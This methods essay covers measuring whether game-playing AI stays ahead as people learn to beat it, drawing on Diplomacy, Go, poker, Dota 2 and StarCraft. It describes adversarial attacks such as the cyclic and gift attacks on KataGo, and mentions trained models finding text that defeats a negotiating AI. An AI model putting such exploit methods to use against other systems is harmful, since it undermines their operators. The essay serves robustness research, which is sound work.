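A frozen policy can still be random. In the board game Diplomacy, players reveal their moves simultaneously, so a predictable player is easy to beat. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested their bots for weaknesses and chose the amount of randomness that made one of them hardest to exploit. An experimenter should fix the amount of randomness but let the random draws vary. If the draws are the same in every game, someone who wins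 once by luck may be able to win again by repeating the same moves from memory.

With language models, stored memory is the easiest layer to overlook. A language model bases each reply on its weights and on the text it receives, which includes its instructions and the conversation so far. If the operator adds the transcript of the first session to that text at the start of the second, the model may respond differently to the same opening offer. A negotiating AI could hold out for a price of 80 because the transcript shows that this buyer gave in at 80 last time. The buyer then faces a different opponent, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Similarly, the adaptive rock-paper-scissors bots changed as their counts of the player's moves grew, although their code stayed the same.

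Clearing the AI's memory after every round prevents this. If the AI needs to remember earlier rounds, for example so that a persuader doesn't contradict itself, the experimenter can instead restore the same starting memory before each session. The AI may still adapt within a session, but the first rounds of different sessions remain comparable.

Developers who run models on their own servers often offer a model under a general name, which they may later point to a newer version, and a dated or numbered name for one specific version. An experimenter should use the specific name and record it with every round. Even then, the developer may change the filters around the model or withdraw the version before the study ends. One proposed check is to send the model the same test messages before each session and see whether the mix of replies shifts. Each message is sent several times because the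 model's replies vary. If the developer has published the weights, the experimenter can avoid most of these problems by running a private copy.

### What freezing gains and what it costs

If the AI is frozen, any trend in the win rate must come from changes in how people play, changes in who is playing, or chance. The experiment still needs comparison groups to tell these apart, but there are no updates to the AI that could be mistaken for human learning or mask it.

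Freezing a policy also makes results reproducible. KataGo's developers have released networks from its whole training history, so researchers can test an attack on versions from before and after it was discovered. They can also add another group of participants a year later and know that the opponent hasn't changed.

The main drawback of freezing an AI is that it may do worse than the same system would in real use, where its operators could repair a weakness after people began to exploit it, as Libratus's nightly patches did in poker. How much worse depends on whether such repairs last. The game itself may also change. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe modifying their AI more than twenty times in ten months, partly because the publisher kept changing the game. They moved it to a new version of the game eight days before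 its most important match. If they had frozen it for a year, it would have been trained for an outdated version.

### Four days of public attempts to beat OpenAI Five

That AI was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, in which two five-player teams each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019, and OpenAI then let the public play against it from 18 to 21 April. OpenAI (2019) explained in its announcement of this "Arena" that it already knew clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot and wanted to find out whether the same was true of the new system.

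In the Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them (99.4%). People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, which is a source of bias (see the discussion of drop-out). According to Berner and colleagues, 29 teams won the other 42. The average team played 2.3 games, so the 99.4% mostly measures how the AI did against teams that were new to it.

The AI was close to unbeatable for the average team, but Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team beat it ten times. According to ONE Esports, the team won those games in a row with a consistent strategy. Its players avoided large fights, spread out to attack along separate paths and blocked the stream of minor units that the AI needed for its own attacks. They used invisibility, which the AI handled badly, to escape and to raid buildings, and bought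 equipment for destroying the main building quickly once it was exposed. Luck can't explain the streak, since even a team with a 30% chance of winning each game would win any given ten in a row only about six times in a million.

How to interpret the streak depends on whether OpenAI Five stayed the same throughout. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the bots' learning, so everyone met the same version and teams could repeat whatever had worked. This gaming news site is not a strong source, since its article also mistakes the bots' 42 losses for 42 winning teams. Consistent with its account, ONE Esports describes the bots as the same ones that had beaten the world champions. But Berner and colleagues date the end of the training run to 22 April, the day after the Arena closed.

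The public probably played a frozen copy of OpenAI Five while training continued in the background, since this is the simplest way to reconcile these accounts. Even if OpenAI had kept updating the public version, it is unlikely to have changed much. The Arena lasted just over three days, which at the average pace of training would have added less than 2% to the AI's 45,000 years of simulated play.

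The public as a whole showed little sign of learning, even though players discussed the AI's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord throughout the event. The first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. WIN.gg counts three winning teams in the first 1,000 games. That leaves 26 more in the remaining 6,257, or about four per 1,000, and the increase could easily be chance.

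OpenAI's Greg Brockman concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against human-programmed bots. He may be right. GamesBeat reports that 63% of the players who beat the AI held the game's highest rank, and the ten-win strategy may have required that level of skill. But the Arena was too short to show how many other strong teams could have copied the strategy. OpenAI also retired the system from competition, so outsiders could not keep testing it.

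### Two Diplomacy experts against six copies

Gray and colleagues looked for weaknesses more systematically, with fewer people. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. The researchers used a version without conversation, so players could signal their intentions only through moves. Each player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. Seven equally good players would therefore average 14.3% each.

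The researchers first trained a network called the blueprint to imitate people's moves in 46,148 online games. Their full system, SearchBot, uses the blueprint to predict how play might continue and searches for an equilibrium mix of moves. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6%, well above parity. However, its opponents didn't know they were playing a bot and had no particular reason to study it.

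Gray and colleagues therefore invited the winner and runner-up of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. In each game, one expert played against six copies of the same bot. The experts played 35 games against each of three bots: the blueprint, SearchBot and an older bot called DipNet.

| Opponent | Experts' average score (parity is 14.3%) |
|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% |
| Blueprint, without search | 22.5% |
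| SearchBot, the blueprint with search | 5.7% |

Comparing the last two bots is especially useful because they share the same network. Adding search turned an opponent that the experts beat on average into one that beat them easily.

With only 35 games per bot, chance could have had a large effect. Because scores must fall between 0 and 100%, an average of 5.7% over 35 independent games has a standard error of at most about 4 points. The experts' result against SearchBot is therefore more than two standard errors below parity. For the blueprint, the same calculation gives a standard error of up to 7 points, so the evidence that the experts could exploit it is weaker.

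For each of the seven starting positions on the map, the experts played five games against DipNet, then five against the blueprint, then five against SearchBot. General practice should have helped them most against SearchBot, which came last, so practice can't explain their low score against it. Tiredness might have contributed, or habits that worked against the weaker bots but hurt them against SearchBot. Reversing the order for half the positions would have tested these explanations.

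Thirty-five games is also too few to learn much about an opponent, especially when two experts share them. If they split the games evenly, each played SearchBot 17 or 18 times. The averages don't show whether the experts had improved by the last few games. Longer experiments of this kind are slow, because SearchBot typically took 2 to 20 minutes to choose its moves each turn.

### Training a program to find the weakness

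A computer can play many more games than an expert, so researchers can train a second program to beat the frozen AI. This gives a partial measure of exploitability. For a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, write u(π, σ) for the AI's average result when it follows policy π and its opponent follows policy σ. If v is the average result that optimal play guarantees, the exploitability of π is

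v − min u(π, σ)

where the minimum is over every policy the opponent could follow. Suppose, for illustration, that a rock-paper-scissors bot plays Rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Counting a win as 1 point and a loss as −1, the bot loses an average of 0.25 points per round. Optimal play would break even, so the bot's exploitability is 0.25.

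Nobody can check every possible counter-strategy in a game as large as Go or Diplomacy. But any opponent that beats the AI, including one trained to do so, gives a lower bound on the AI's exploitability, because the best counter-strategy must do at least as well. Freezing the AI makes such an opponent much easier to train. If every other player follows a fixed policy, the learner can treat them as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

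This is also a lower bound on how much there is for people to learn about the AI, though they may not learn it or be able to carry out the winning strategy if they do. Gray and colleagues trained an opponent that scored at least 54% against six copies of the blueprint, nearly 40 points above parity. Human experts were only about 8 points above parity against the same bot with the same amount of randomness, so they had found roughly a fifth of the available advantage.

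A bot that calculated on every turn its best reply to the blueprint's likely moves did even better, scoring 69.3% against six copies of the blueprint, though these copies played less randomly. It scored only 11.1% against SearchBot, because a strategy built to exploit one opponent may fail against another.

SearchBot was too slow to train against, so the researchers trained a faster network to imitate it, then trained an opponent that scored at least 42% against the imitation. They argue that SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable than its imitation. That is plausible, since the imitation is weaker, but the experiment does not measure SearchBot's own weaknesses. The experts' failure to beat SearchBot in 35 games doesn't rule out such weaknesses either.

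### KataGo's blind spot

The clearest example of a weakness that people could exploit but had not found themselves comes from Go. After adding the rule about passing, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a new opponent against frozen copies of KataGo. They could feed positions into KataGo's network and see its output, but not its weights. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

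The new opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. If both sides play Black equally often, an optimal player would win at least half the games, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points. The opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched far more, using ten million visits per move. Yet amateur players could beat the opponent, because it didn't play Go well in general.

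The attacking program won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo often failed to detect the danger until the move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied records of these games and learned to carry out this "cyclic attack" without a computer's help. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even beat it after giving it nine free stones, a handicap that would normally make his defeat almost certain.

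From December 2022, KataGo's developers used positions typical of the attack as starting points for a small share of its training games. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after further training against the improved networks. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The win rates below are all for new or retrained opponents that used some form of cyclic attack.

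| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on positions from the attack | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on positions from later attacks | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

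The figure of 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research published by FAR.AI, where several of the researchers worked. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

These defences made attacks harder without preventing them, and training a successful attacker often took only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the network it beat. Defending against one known attack was easy, but the protection didn't extend to variations that a human player would handle just as easily. This reduces the concern that freezing makes a system look weaker than it would be in use, because operators can quickly repair the weakness people are exploiting but may leave a similar one. The newest network in these tests dates from May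 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat.

The same Go expert tried several of the new attacks by hand. With one cyclic attack, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but with another he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He won with the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit. He failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits, probably because the attack depends on controlling KataGo's search more precisely than a person can. A trained AI opponent's win rate can therefore greatly overstate what people could achieve.

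### Why ordinary players may never find an exploit

KataGo appeared in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts played against it and used it to analyse their games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its blind spots before their research in 2022. A long-term study of these users would probably have found that KataGo won almost every game and that its win rate showed no sign of falling, although anyone who knew the attack could have beaten it.

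One reason is that the attack looks like bad play. Someone trying to improve at Go has no motive to build positions that lose to amateurs. A player who tried the attack and reviewed the unfinished game with KataGo would also have seen little sign that it was promising, because KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game.

Training may also remove the weaknesses that people would find most easily. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out that this tends to expose simple exploits. The remaining weaknesses are likely to be in positions that neither the program nor ordinary players often reach.

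Even a dedicated search for weaknesses may make no visible progress for a long time. The program that learned the cyclic attack improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo used a lot of search. If researchers had stopped early, they might have concluded that KataGo was secure. A flat learning curve from people who have each played 50 games is much weaker evidence that an AI is secure.

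The number of players matters as well as the number of rounds. Suppose a player has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an exploit in each game. After 50 games, only about 5% of players will have found it, and the average win rate will barely have changed. But with 3,000 players, that is about 150 people, any of whom could publish it. Because an experiment that keeps participants apart measures what individuals learn by themselves, it may greatly underestimate what the public would learn together.

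### Teaching people the exploit

The Go research suggests a way to separate weaknesses that people haven't found from weaknesses they can't use. The experimenter would first train an opponent against a frozen copy of the AI, then randomly assign some participants to study the games that opponent won and others to study ordinary games for the same amount of time. Both groups would then play the same frozen copy for the same number of rounds.

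Suppose the AI wins 85% of late rounds against people who studied ordinary games, 45% against people who studied the exploit, and 5% against the trained opponent. These illustrative figures would mean that people can cut the AI's win rate by 40 points if someone shows them how, and that the trained opponent cuts it by another 40 through calculation or precision that people lack. If both groups of people did equally badly, the exploit would matter mainly to opponents with their own software.

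This design requires someone to find the exploit first, and training an opponent to do so takes a lot of compute. Searches that need less compute may help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that looks for a varied set of situations in which an AI plays badly, without training an opponent. Participants would still need a strategy for steering the game towards these situations, but the list would give them somewhere to start.

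For a negotiating or persuasive AI, the trained opponent could be another language model. This opponent might succeed with strange strings of text that no person would think of writing, or with natural-sounding arguments that happen to work on the tested AI. Only the arguments would be likely to spread among human opponents, so the experimenter should have people try the winning messages in their own words before counting them as a threat to the AI's lasting advantage.

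## AI policies that are updated during the evaluation

Developers sometimes update an AI's policy while people are learning to beat it. They may retrain or patch the AI, give it a new prompt, or let it carry memory from one session to the next. The result then measures the AI together with the process that changes it. If the AI wins a long match, its program, engineers and computers have together stayed ahead of the players, but perhaps no single version of the program could have done so.

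W(v, k) is the win rate of version v against people who have already played k rounds against the AI. If the AI is frozen during the evaluation, v stays fixed while k grows. If it is updated, both change together, so nobody observes how the first version would do against experienced players or how the last would do against newcomers.

### Libratus's nightly repairs

The poker program Libratus, built at Carnegie Mellon University, is a well-documented example. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, against four professionals who specialised in the game. The match lasted 20 days, and the professionals' prize money depended partly on their results. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind is a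 compulsory bet, here 100 chips, so Libratus gained nearly 15 chips per hand and about 1.77 million in total. The p-value was 0.0002 if the hands are treated as independent trials under the same conditions, but the researchers note that both sides adapted during the match.

Texas hold'em has four betting rounds. In the first two, Libratus mostly followed a strategy computed in advance, called the blueprint. For the last two, it worked out a more detailed strategy during the hand. The blueprint covered only some bet sizes, so Libratus treated any other early bet as a nearby size in the blueprint. If the blueprint had replies to bets of 300 and 400 chips but none in between, for example, a professional who bet 350 would get a reply meant for one of those sizes and might profit from the mismatch over many hands.

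A third component, the self-improver, reduced this error. Each day it ranked the professionals' first-round bet sizes by frequency and by distance from the nearest size in the blueprint. It then picked three, about as many as the available computers could typically handle in 24 hours, and computed responses to them overnight. Responses that were accurate enough by morning went into the blueprint.

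In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm describes these gaps as holes that the professionals had found and exploited. But the rule for choosing which gaps to repair accounted for how often the professionals used a bet size, not how much they won with it, so Libratus may have been losing very little through some of the gaps that were repaired.

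Brown and Sandholm say that the repairs work against all opponents because Libratus computed sound replies to a bet instead of modelling the opponent's habits. They describe one type of repair as riskier and even exploitative. This type assumed that opponents would rely on the new bet size, so Libratus used it only when they did so most of the time.

Libratus also varied its bet sizes between hands, separately from the nightly repairs. When it started computing a detailed strategy for the rest of a hand, it raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random percentage of up to 8%. This made Libratus harder to learn, but the rule never changed, so a frozen copy would have varied its bets in the same way. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* reports that some of the professionals thought Libratus was playing differently against each person and others thought it was adapting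 to their styles during play, but it was doing neither.

### What the match could not separate

Libratus led for the first three days, but by the end of the sixth the professionals were within 50,000 chips. They studied the hand records together every night, and after the sixth day they decided to reraise every hand with a bet size they expected to work well. They lost heavily, and the gap kept growing. Les, one of the four professionals, told Engadget that Libratus "just kept improving every single day".

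The repairs probably don't explain the first day of that collapse. Libratus could only repair gaps around bets it had already seen, so unless the professionals had used that size before, it had no new reply ready. More likely, the plan was poor against the existing strategy, or they were unlucky, as Les and Kim partly concede. The repairs could have mattered more on later days, because the selection rule picked out heavily used bet sizes. The professionals also shifted more of their aggression into the early betting, probably to avoid the later rounds where Libratus was strongest, and the nightly repairs covered only the early betting.

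Other things changed too. Kim said he became frustrated and made big mistakes late in the match. The players also lacked the statistical displays they use online, so they couldn't tell whether Libratus was really folding less often. The discussion of how many rounds are enough covers whether the match was long enough to reveal a trend at all.

Brown and Sandholm also tested Libratus against their earlier champion program, Baby Tartanian8. Libratus's blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With the solver for later rounds added, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of error of 28. These tests show the value of the solver but not of the self-improver, which needs an opponent that searches for gaps in its strategy.

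### Claudico and changes made by hand

Carnegie Mellon's previous program, Claudico, had played 80,000 hands against four professionals in 2015. Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's developers, describes the match in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*. The humans won by 732,713 chips, or about 0.092 big blinds per hand. The margin was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, and the university called the match a statistical tie.

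Claudico had the same kind of weakness that Libratus later repaired overnight. If a player bet x times the pot, and A and B were the nearest smaller and larger bets that Claudico knew, it treated the bet as A with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and as B otherwise. For a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500, x is 0.2. If the nearest known options were no bet (A = 0) and a quarter of the pot (B = 0.25), Claudico ignored the bet one time in six. It then went on with the wrong pot size in mind. In one hand it folded after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, because it was following a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, seemed to regard this as its biggest weakness, and Ganzfried notes that such errors could become costly against people who deliberately provoke them.

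Claudico also changed during this match, so the match can't serve as a fixed-policy comparison for Libratus's. Spice and Watts (2015), in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, report that a supercomputer kept refining Claudico's strategy throughout the event. The team also tried different software modules, according to *Poker Pros School Computer on No-Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015). Libratus had an automatic routine aimed at the bets its opponents actually used, while some of the changes to Claudico depended on its developers' judgement during the match.

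One such change may have been a mistake. Claudico sometimes bet many times the size of the pot. Its developers removed these large bets partway through because they decided it was choosing the wrong hands to bluff with. After the match, Kim told Ganzfried that the professionals had analysed the bets and found that Claudico was profiting from them.

Claudico's results improved in the second half of the match, when Sandholm thought it played much better, but the improvement could easily be luck. *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) put the humans' lead at 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands, or 149 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Over the remaining 37,900 hands, they gained only 28 thousandths per hand, a difference of 121. The significance level of the final result implies a standard error of about 50 thousandths for the whole match, and so about 100 for the difference between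 its halves. Another count put the halfway lead at only 458,000 chips, which would make the difference smaller.

Comparing the two matches can't show how much Libratus's repairs helped, either. The team scrapped Claudico and started again, according to Communications of the ACM, so the two programs differed in almost every respect. Les and Kim played in both matches, but what they had learned about Claudico may not have helped them much against Libratus.

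### AlphaStar's rotating agents

The AI that players face can also change without any updates. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each at StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of what their opponent is doing. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch first and then, after another week of training, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz.

AlphaStar was a group of agents trained by playing one another in a "league". Press reports such as COGconnected's *A Well-Trained AI Took on StarCraft II Pros* state that it used a different agent in each game. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) supports this, explaining that the final agent was drawn at random "without replacement" from the strongest mixture of agents in the league, so no agent would be drawn twice. Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) reports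 that AlphaStar used a completely different strategy in each of its five games against TLO.

Rotation prevents players from learning a particular opponent's weaknesses because they start every game against an agent they haven't played before. If TLO noticed in the first game that his opponent neglected its defences on one side, he could use this in the second game only if the next agent had the same habit. All ten wins came in first encounters, so they can't show whether a professional could learn to beat any one agent, though they are good evidence that the training method produces strong agents. Players could still learn habits that the whole league shared, since all the agents came from the same training process.

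Drawing agents with replacement would slow learning without preventing it. If five agents take turns at random and a player needs 20 games to work out each one, learning about all five takes around 100 games, assuming the player can tell which one is playing. The pool can also be frozen. The random draw is then part of the policy, like Libratus's random bet sizes, and people can learn about the mixture as a whole.

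MaNa won a later exhibition game against a new prototype, which had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map as people do. The earlier agents could see all visible units at once. 9to5Google linked his win to the extra time he'd had to analyse the AI. That may have helped, but we can't tell from one game how much was due to his experience and how much to the prototype's handicaps.

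In DeepMind's next evaluation, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, entered three training stages of AlphaStar anonymously on the game's public server. The early version ranked above 84% of players and the final version above 99.8%. The researchers were more explicit this time about the evaluation's limits, stating that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". They compared earlier and later versions of the AI against people who were mostly new to it. To separate the effect of updating the AI from the effect of people learning, an experimenter would also need to test a fixed version against people who play it repeatedly.

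### Crossing versions with experience

The full design proposed here tests the first and last versions of the AI against both players who are new to it and players who have experience with it. The experimenter saves a copy of the first version and randomly divides the participants into two groups. One group plays the AI throughout the evaluation as it is updated, while the other practises the game against other opponents. At the end, the experimenter randomly assigns half of each group to the first version and half to the last, without telling them which they face. The win rates below are illustrative.

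| AI's win rate | New people | Experienced people | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 65% | 55% | −10 points |
| Last version | 66% | 63% | −3 points |
| Effect of updating | +1 point | +8 points | |

People had learned enough to lower the first version's score by 10 points. An observer could miss most of this learning, because an ordinary match against the updated AI would show only a fall from 65% to 63%. Updating added 8 points against these experienced players but only 1 point against newcomers. It therefore mainly repaired a weakness that people had learned to exploit, since a general improvement in the AI's play should have produced a similar gain against newcomers.

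The 2-point fall can't be divided into fixed shares for experience and updating, because the effect of each depends on the other. If experience is counted first, it accounts for a 10-point fall and updating for an 8-point gain. If updating is counted first, it accounts for a 1-point gain and experience for a 3-point fall. The most useful single figure is the 7-point difference between the two effects of updating. Even if rounds are independent, an 80% chance of detecting this difference requires about 1,500 rounds in each of the four cells, compared with about 600 per cell for the 8-point gain alone.

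The updates may have raised the AI's win rate to 63% by removing the weakness, or by replacing it with another that people haven't found yet. In the second case, the updates only made the AI unfamiliar again, which restarted the novelty effect. To find out which happened, the experimenter can freeze the last version and let the experienced group keep playing against it. If the AI's win rate then drops towards 55%, the improvement didn't last. The retrained attacks on KataGo suggest that this can happen.

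People may also forget how to beat the first version once their tricks stop working against its successors. The 55% would then be too high, and the value of updating would look too small. Running a frozen copy in parallel prevents this. In every session, software randomly assigns some rounds to the first version and the rest to the current one, so players keep practicing their old tricks and the experimenter can track the gap between the versions as it grows. The drawback is that players get more chances to study the first version than they would in an ordinary match.

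Libratus's developers could have kept the first day's version running in parallel and had the professionals play against it in a random share of hands. This would have measured how much the repairs helped against experienced opponents, without recruiting anyone else. Recruiting equally skilled newcomers to Libratus would have been much harder, because so few people play this form of poker at that level.

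### Keeping the updates measurable

A useful log includes the version that played each round and, for each update, when it happened, what it changed, which data prompted it and who approved it. The system should save every version in a form that can play again.

With a detailed log, an experimenter could test individual repairs. Suppose a program like Libratus has computing time for three repairs a night. It could list the six most promising gaps, repair three at random and leave the others for later. If the players' winnings from the repaired bet sizes fall further than their winnings from the unrepaired ones, the repairs worked. The experimenter should compare total winnings from each size, not the average per bet, since players may respond to a repair by giving up that bet. Poker results are so noisy that this would take many nights, but the method would also work in games where luck matters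 less.

The experimenter should also set the update schedule in advance. Otherwise, developers will tend to make updates after bad days, and useless updates will look effective. Take an AI that always has a 60% chance of winning and plays 100 rounds a day. If its developers change something after every day on which it wins fewer than 55 rounds, it will win about 52% of rounds on those days and 60% on the days that follow. The changes will seem to add about 8 percentage points on average even if they do nothing. Updating every night, or on randomly chosen nights, avoids this error.

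Changes that engineers make during a match need similar rules. Banning them would be unrealistic for a system that engineers will maintain in use, but if they are unlimited, the match partly measures how clever and attentive the developers were that week. A reasonable compromise is to treat the engineers as part of the system and limit their hours, their computing power and the data they can see. They should also write down what they expect each change to achieve before making it. A parallel copy can test whether a change helped. For example, running a copy of Claudico that kept its large bets would have shown whether removing them was an improvement.

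### Which evaluation better predicts real use

The case for updating the policy during an evaluation is that a test of a frozen policy leaves out the repairs a real operator would make. Updating also tests whether the operator can notice a weakness and repair it without breaking something else.

The updates in a match may be nothing like those in real use. Libratus used about 600 of a supercomputer's 846 nodes to play four people and repair its strategy against three bet sizes a night. A commercial operator may release an update every few months, for reasons unrelated to any weakness opponents have found, and may have thousands of opponents searching for weaknesses at once. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't repair the copies other people are running. For these systems, a test with a frozen policy is closer to real use.

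The AI's average win rate against experienced people depends most on how quickly they find weaknesses and how quickly the operator fixes them. Suppose that after each repair people need s days to find another weakness, and the operator then needs r days to fix it. People can exploit the system for a fraction r/(r + s) of the time. If they need seven days and the operator needs one, they can exploit it an eighth of the time. With the illustrative win rates above, the AI would then average 62%, close to the 63% of the updated test. If people need one day and the operator needs seven, it would average 56%, close to the frozen AI's 55%.

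An experimenter who can run only one of the two tests should usually choose the one with the frozen policy, because its result can still be interpreted clearly if the update process later changes. A test with nightly updates predicts real use only if the operator keeps repairing the policy that quickly.

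## Telling players who or what they face

Even when an AI's policy stays the same, its win rate may depend on what the experimenter tells people about it. If people know their opponent is an AI, they may expect different play and try harder or less hard. If they know it is the same opponent as last time, they can use what they learned about it.

Players can know which opponent they face without knowing whether it is a person or a program, and vice versa. An online poker player may notice that a certain account raises too often without suspecting that a program runs it. On a site where every opponent is a program and the names change after each hand, a player knows what kind of opponent it is but can't connect one hand with the next. Knowing the kind of opponent can also affect how people use what they know about a particular one. In Terada and Yamada's matching game, players exploited habits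 mainly in opponents that looked like machines.

### Crossing the actual opponent with the stated one

An experimenter can separate the effect of what people believe about their opponent from the effect of how the AI plays by varying the actual opponent and its description independently. The win rates below are illustrative and show how often the opponent beats the participant.

| Actual opponent | Described as a human | Described as "a human or an AI" | Described as an AI |
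|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| AI | 60% | 58% | 54% |

Comparing cells in the same row isolates the effect of belief, because the opponent is the same and only the description changes. The AI does 6 points worse when people are told it is an AI. Comparing cells in the same column isolates the effect of behaviour. When both opponents are described as human, the AI does 10 points better than a person.

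Many experiments include only the two truthful cells, a human described as a human and an AI described as an AI. If Y(a, s) is the win rate of actual opponent a under description s, the difference between those cells is

Y(AI, AI) − Y(human, human) = [Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human)] + [Y(AI, human) − Y(human, human)]

or 4 = −6 + 10 in the example. An experimenter with only those two cells would see a lead of 4 points and couldn't tell that it combines much stronger play with a penalty for being recognised.

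If the 6-point penalty shrinks as people play more, part of the AI's early result came from players' expectations rather than its skill. If the penalty remains, the size of the AI's lasting advantage depends on whether people know they are playing an AI. Researchers who report a lasting advantage should therefore state what participants were told about whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

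The comparison within a row is harder to interpret when the opponent reacts to the participant. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds against each of three opponents, described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo. The stated identity significantly affected most of the study's measures of cooperation. But from the second round on, the model could adjust to the participant's earlier choices, so someone who distrusted the "program" may also have received worse treatment from it.

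### A bot that did better when people thought it was human

The best-known experiment with this crossed design used the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. For *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds with one partner. The bot partners used S++, an algorithm that can learn effective play within a few rounds.

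| Actual partner | Participants told "human" | Participants told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 | 180 |
| Bot | 160 | 188 |

Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with humans, combining both descriptions of the partner. The bot's advantage grew during the game because cooperation between humans declined while the bot kept its partners cooperating. Telling participants that they faced a bot lowered their cooperation with it by about 10 percentage points, which eliminated its advantage. The researchers told an extra group of 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

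How the partner was described had no significant effect on cooperation in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a partner described as a bot, regardless of its earlier moves. The difference in round 2 was about as large as the difference between a 50% and a 61% chance of cooperating.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found no significant change in the effect of the description over 50 rounds, and they conclude that people did not recover from their bias despite the bot's cooperative behaviour. The penalty for disclosure therefore doesn't look like a novelty effect, at least on this timescale. However, the bot may have helped sustain the penalty. The bot, S++, lowers its target payoff after poor results, which makes it less likely to seek mutual cooperation. Its target fell further when people knew it was a bot. A partner that always responded to cooperation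 in the same way would better test whether the bias fades.

### Measuring what players believe

A description can only affect people who believe it. After the game, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues asked participants to recall what they had been told about their partner, and excluded the ten who could not, as well as those participants' partners. This checks memory rather than belief, since someone can remember the word "human" and still think it was a lie.

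Leaving out the description doesn't guarantee that people will be uncertain about what they face. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot about a policy, with or without a label identifying it as an AI. In every group, even the unlabelled one, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

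In a game played by pressing buttons, people have fewer clues about whether their opponent is a human or an AI, and their beliefs may drift as they gain experience. Suppose that the AI's win rate in the example above falls linearly from 60% when people are sure they face a human to 54% when they are sure they face an AI. The 58% under the neutral description then implies that people put the chance of facing an AI at one-third on average. If that average rises to 90% over several sessions, the win rate drops to 54.6%, even if nobody has learned any of the AI's habits. An analyst who didn't measure beliefs would probably attribute that 3.4-point drop to opponent-specific learning.

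A reasonable procedure, proposed here, is to ask players after each session how likely they think it is that the opponent was an AI, how likely that it was the same opponent as last time, and how strong it seemed. The last question is useful even when everyone knows they are using an AI. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbot use over several sessions, people in every group saw the chatbot as increasingly competent and felt closer to it over time.

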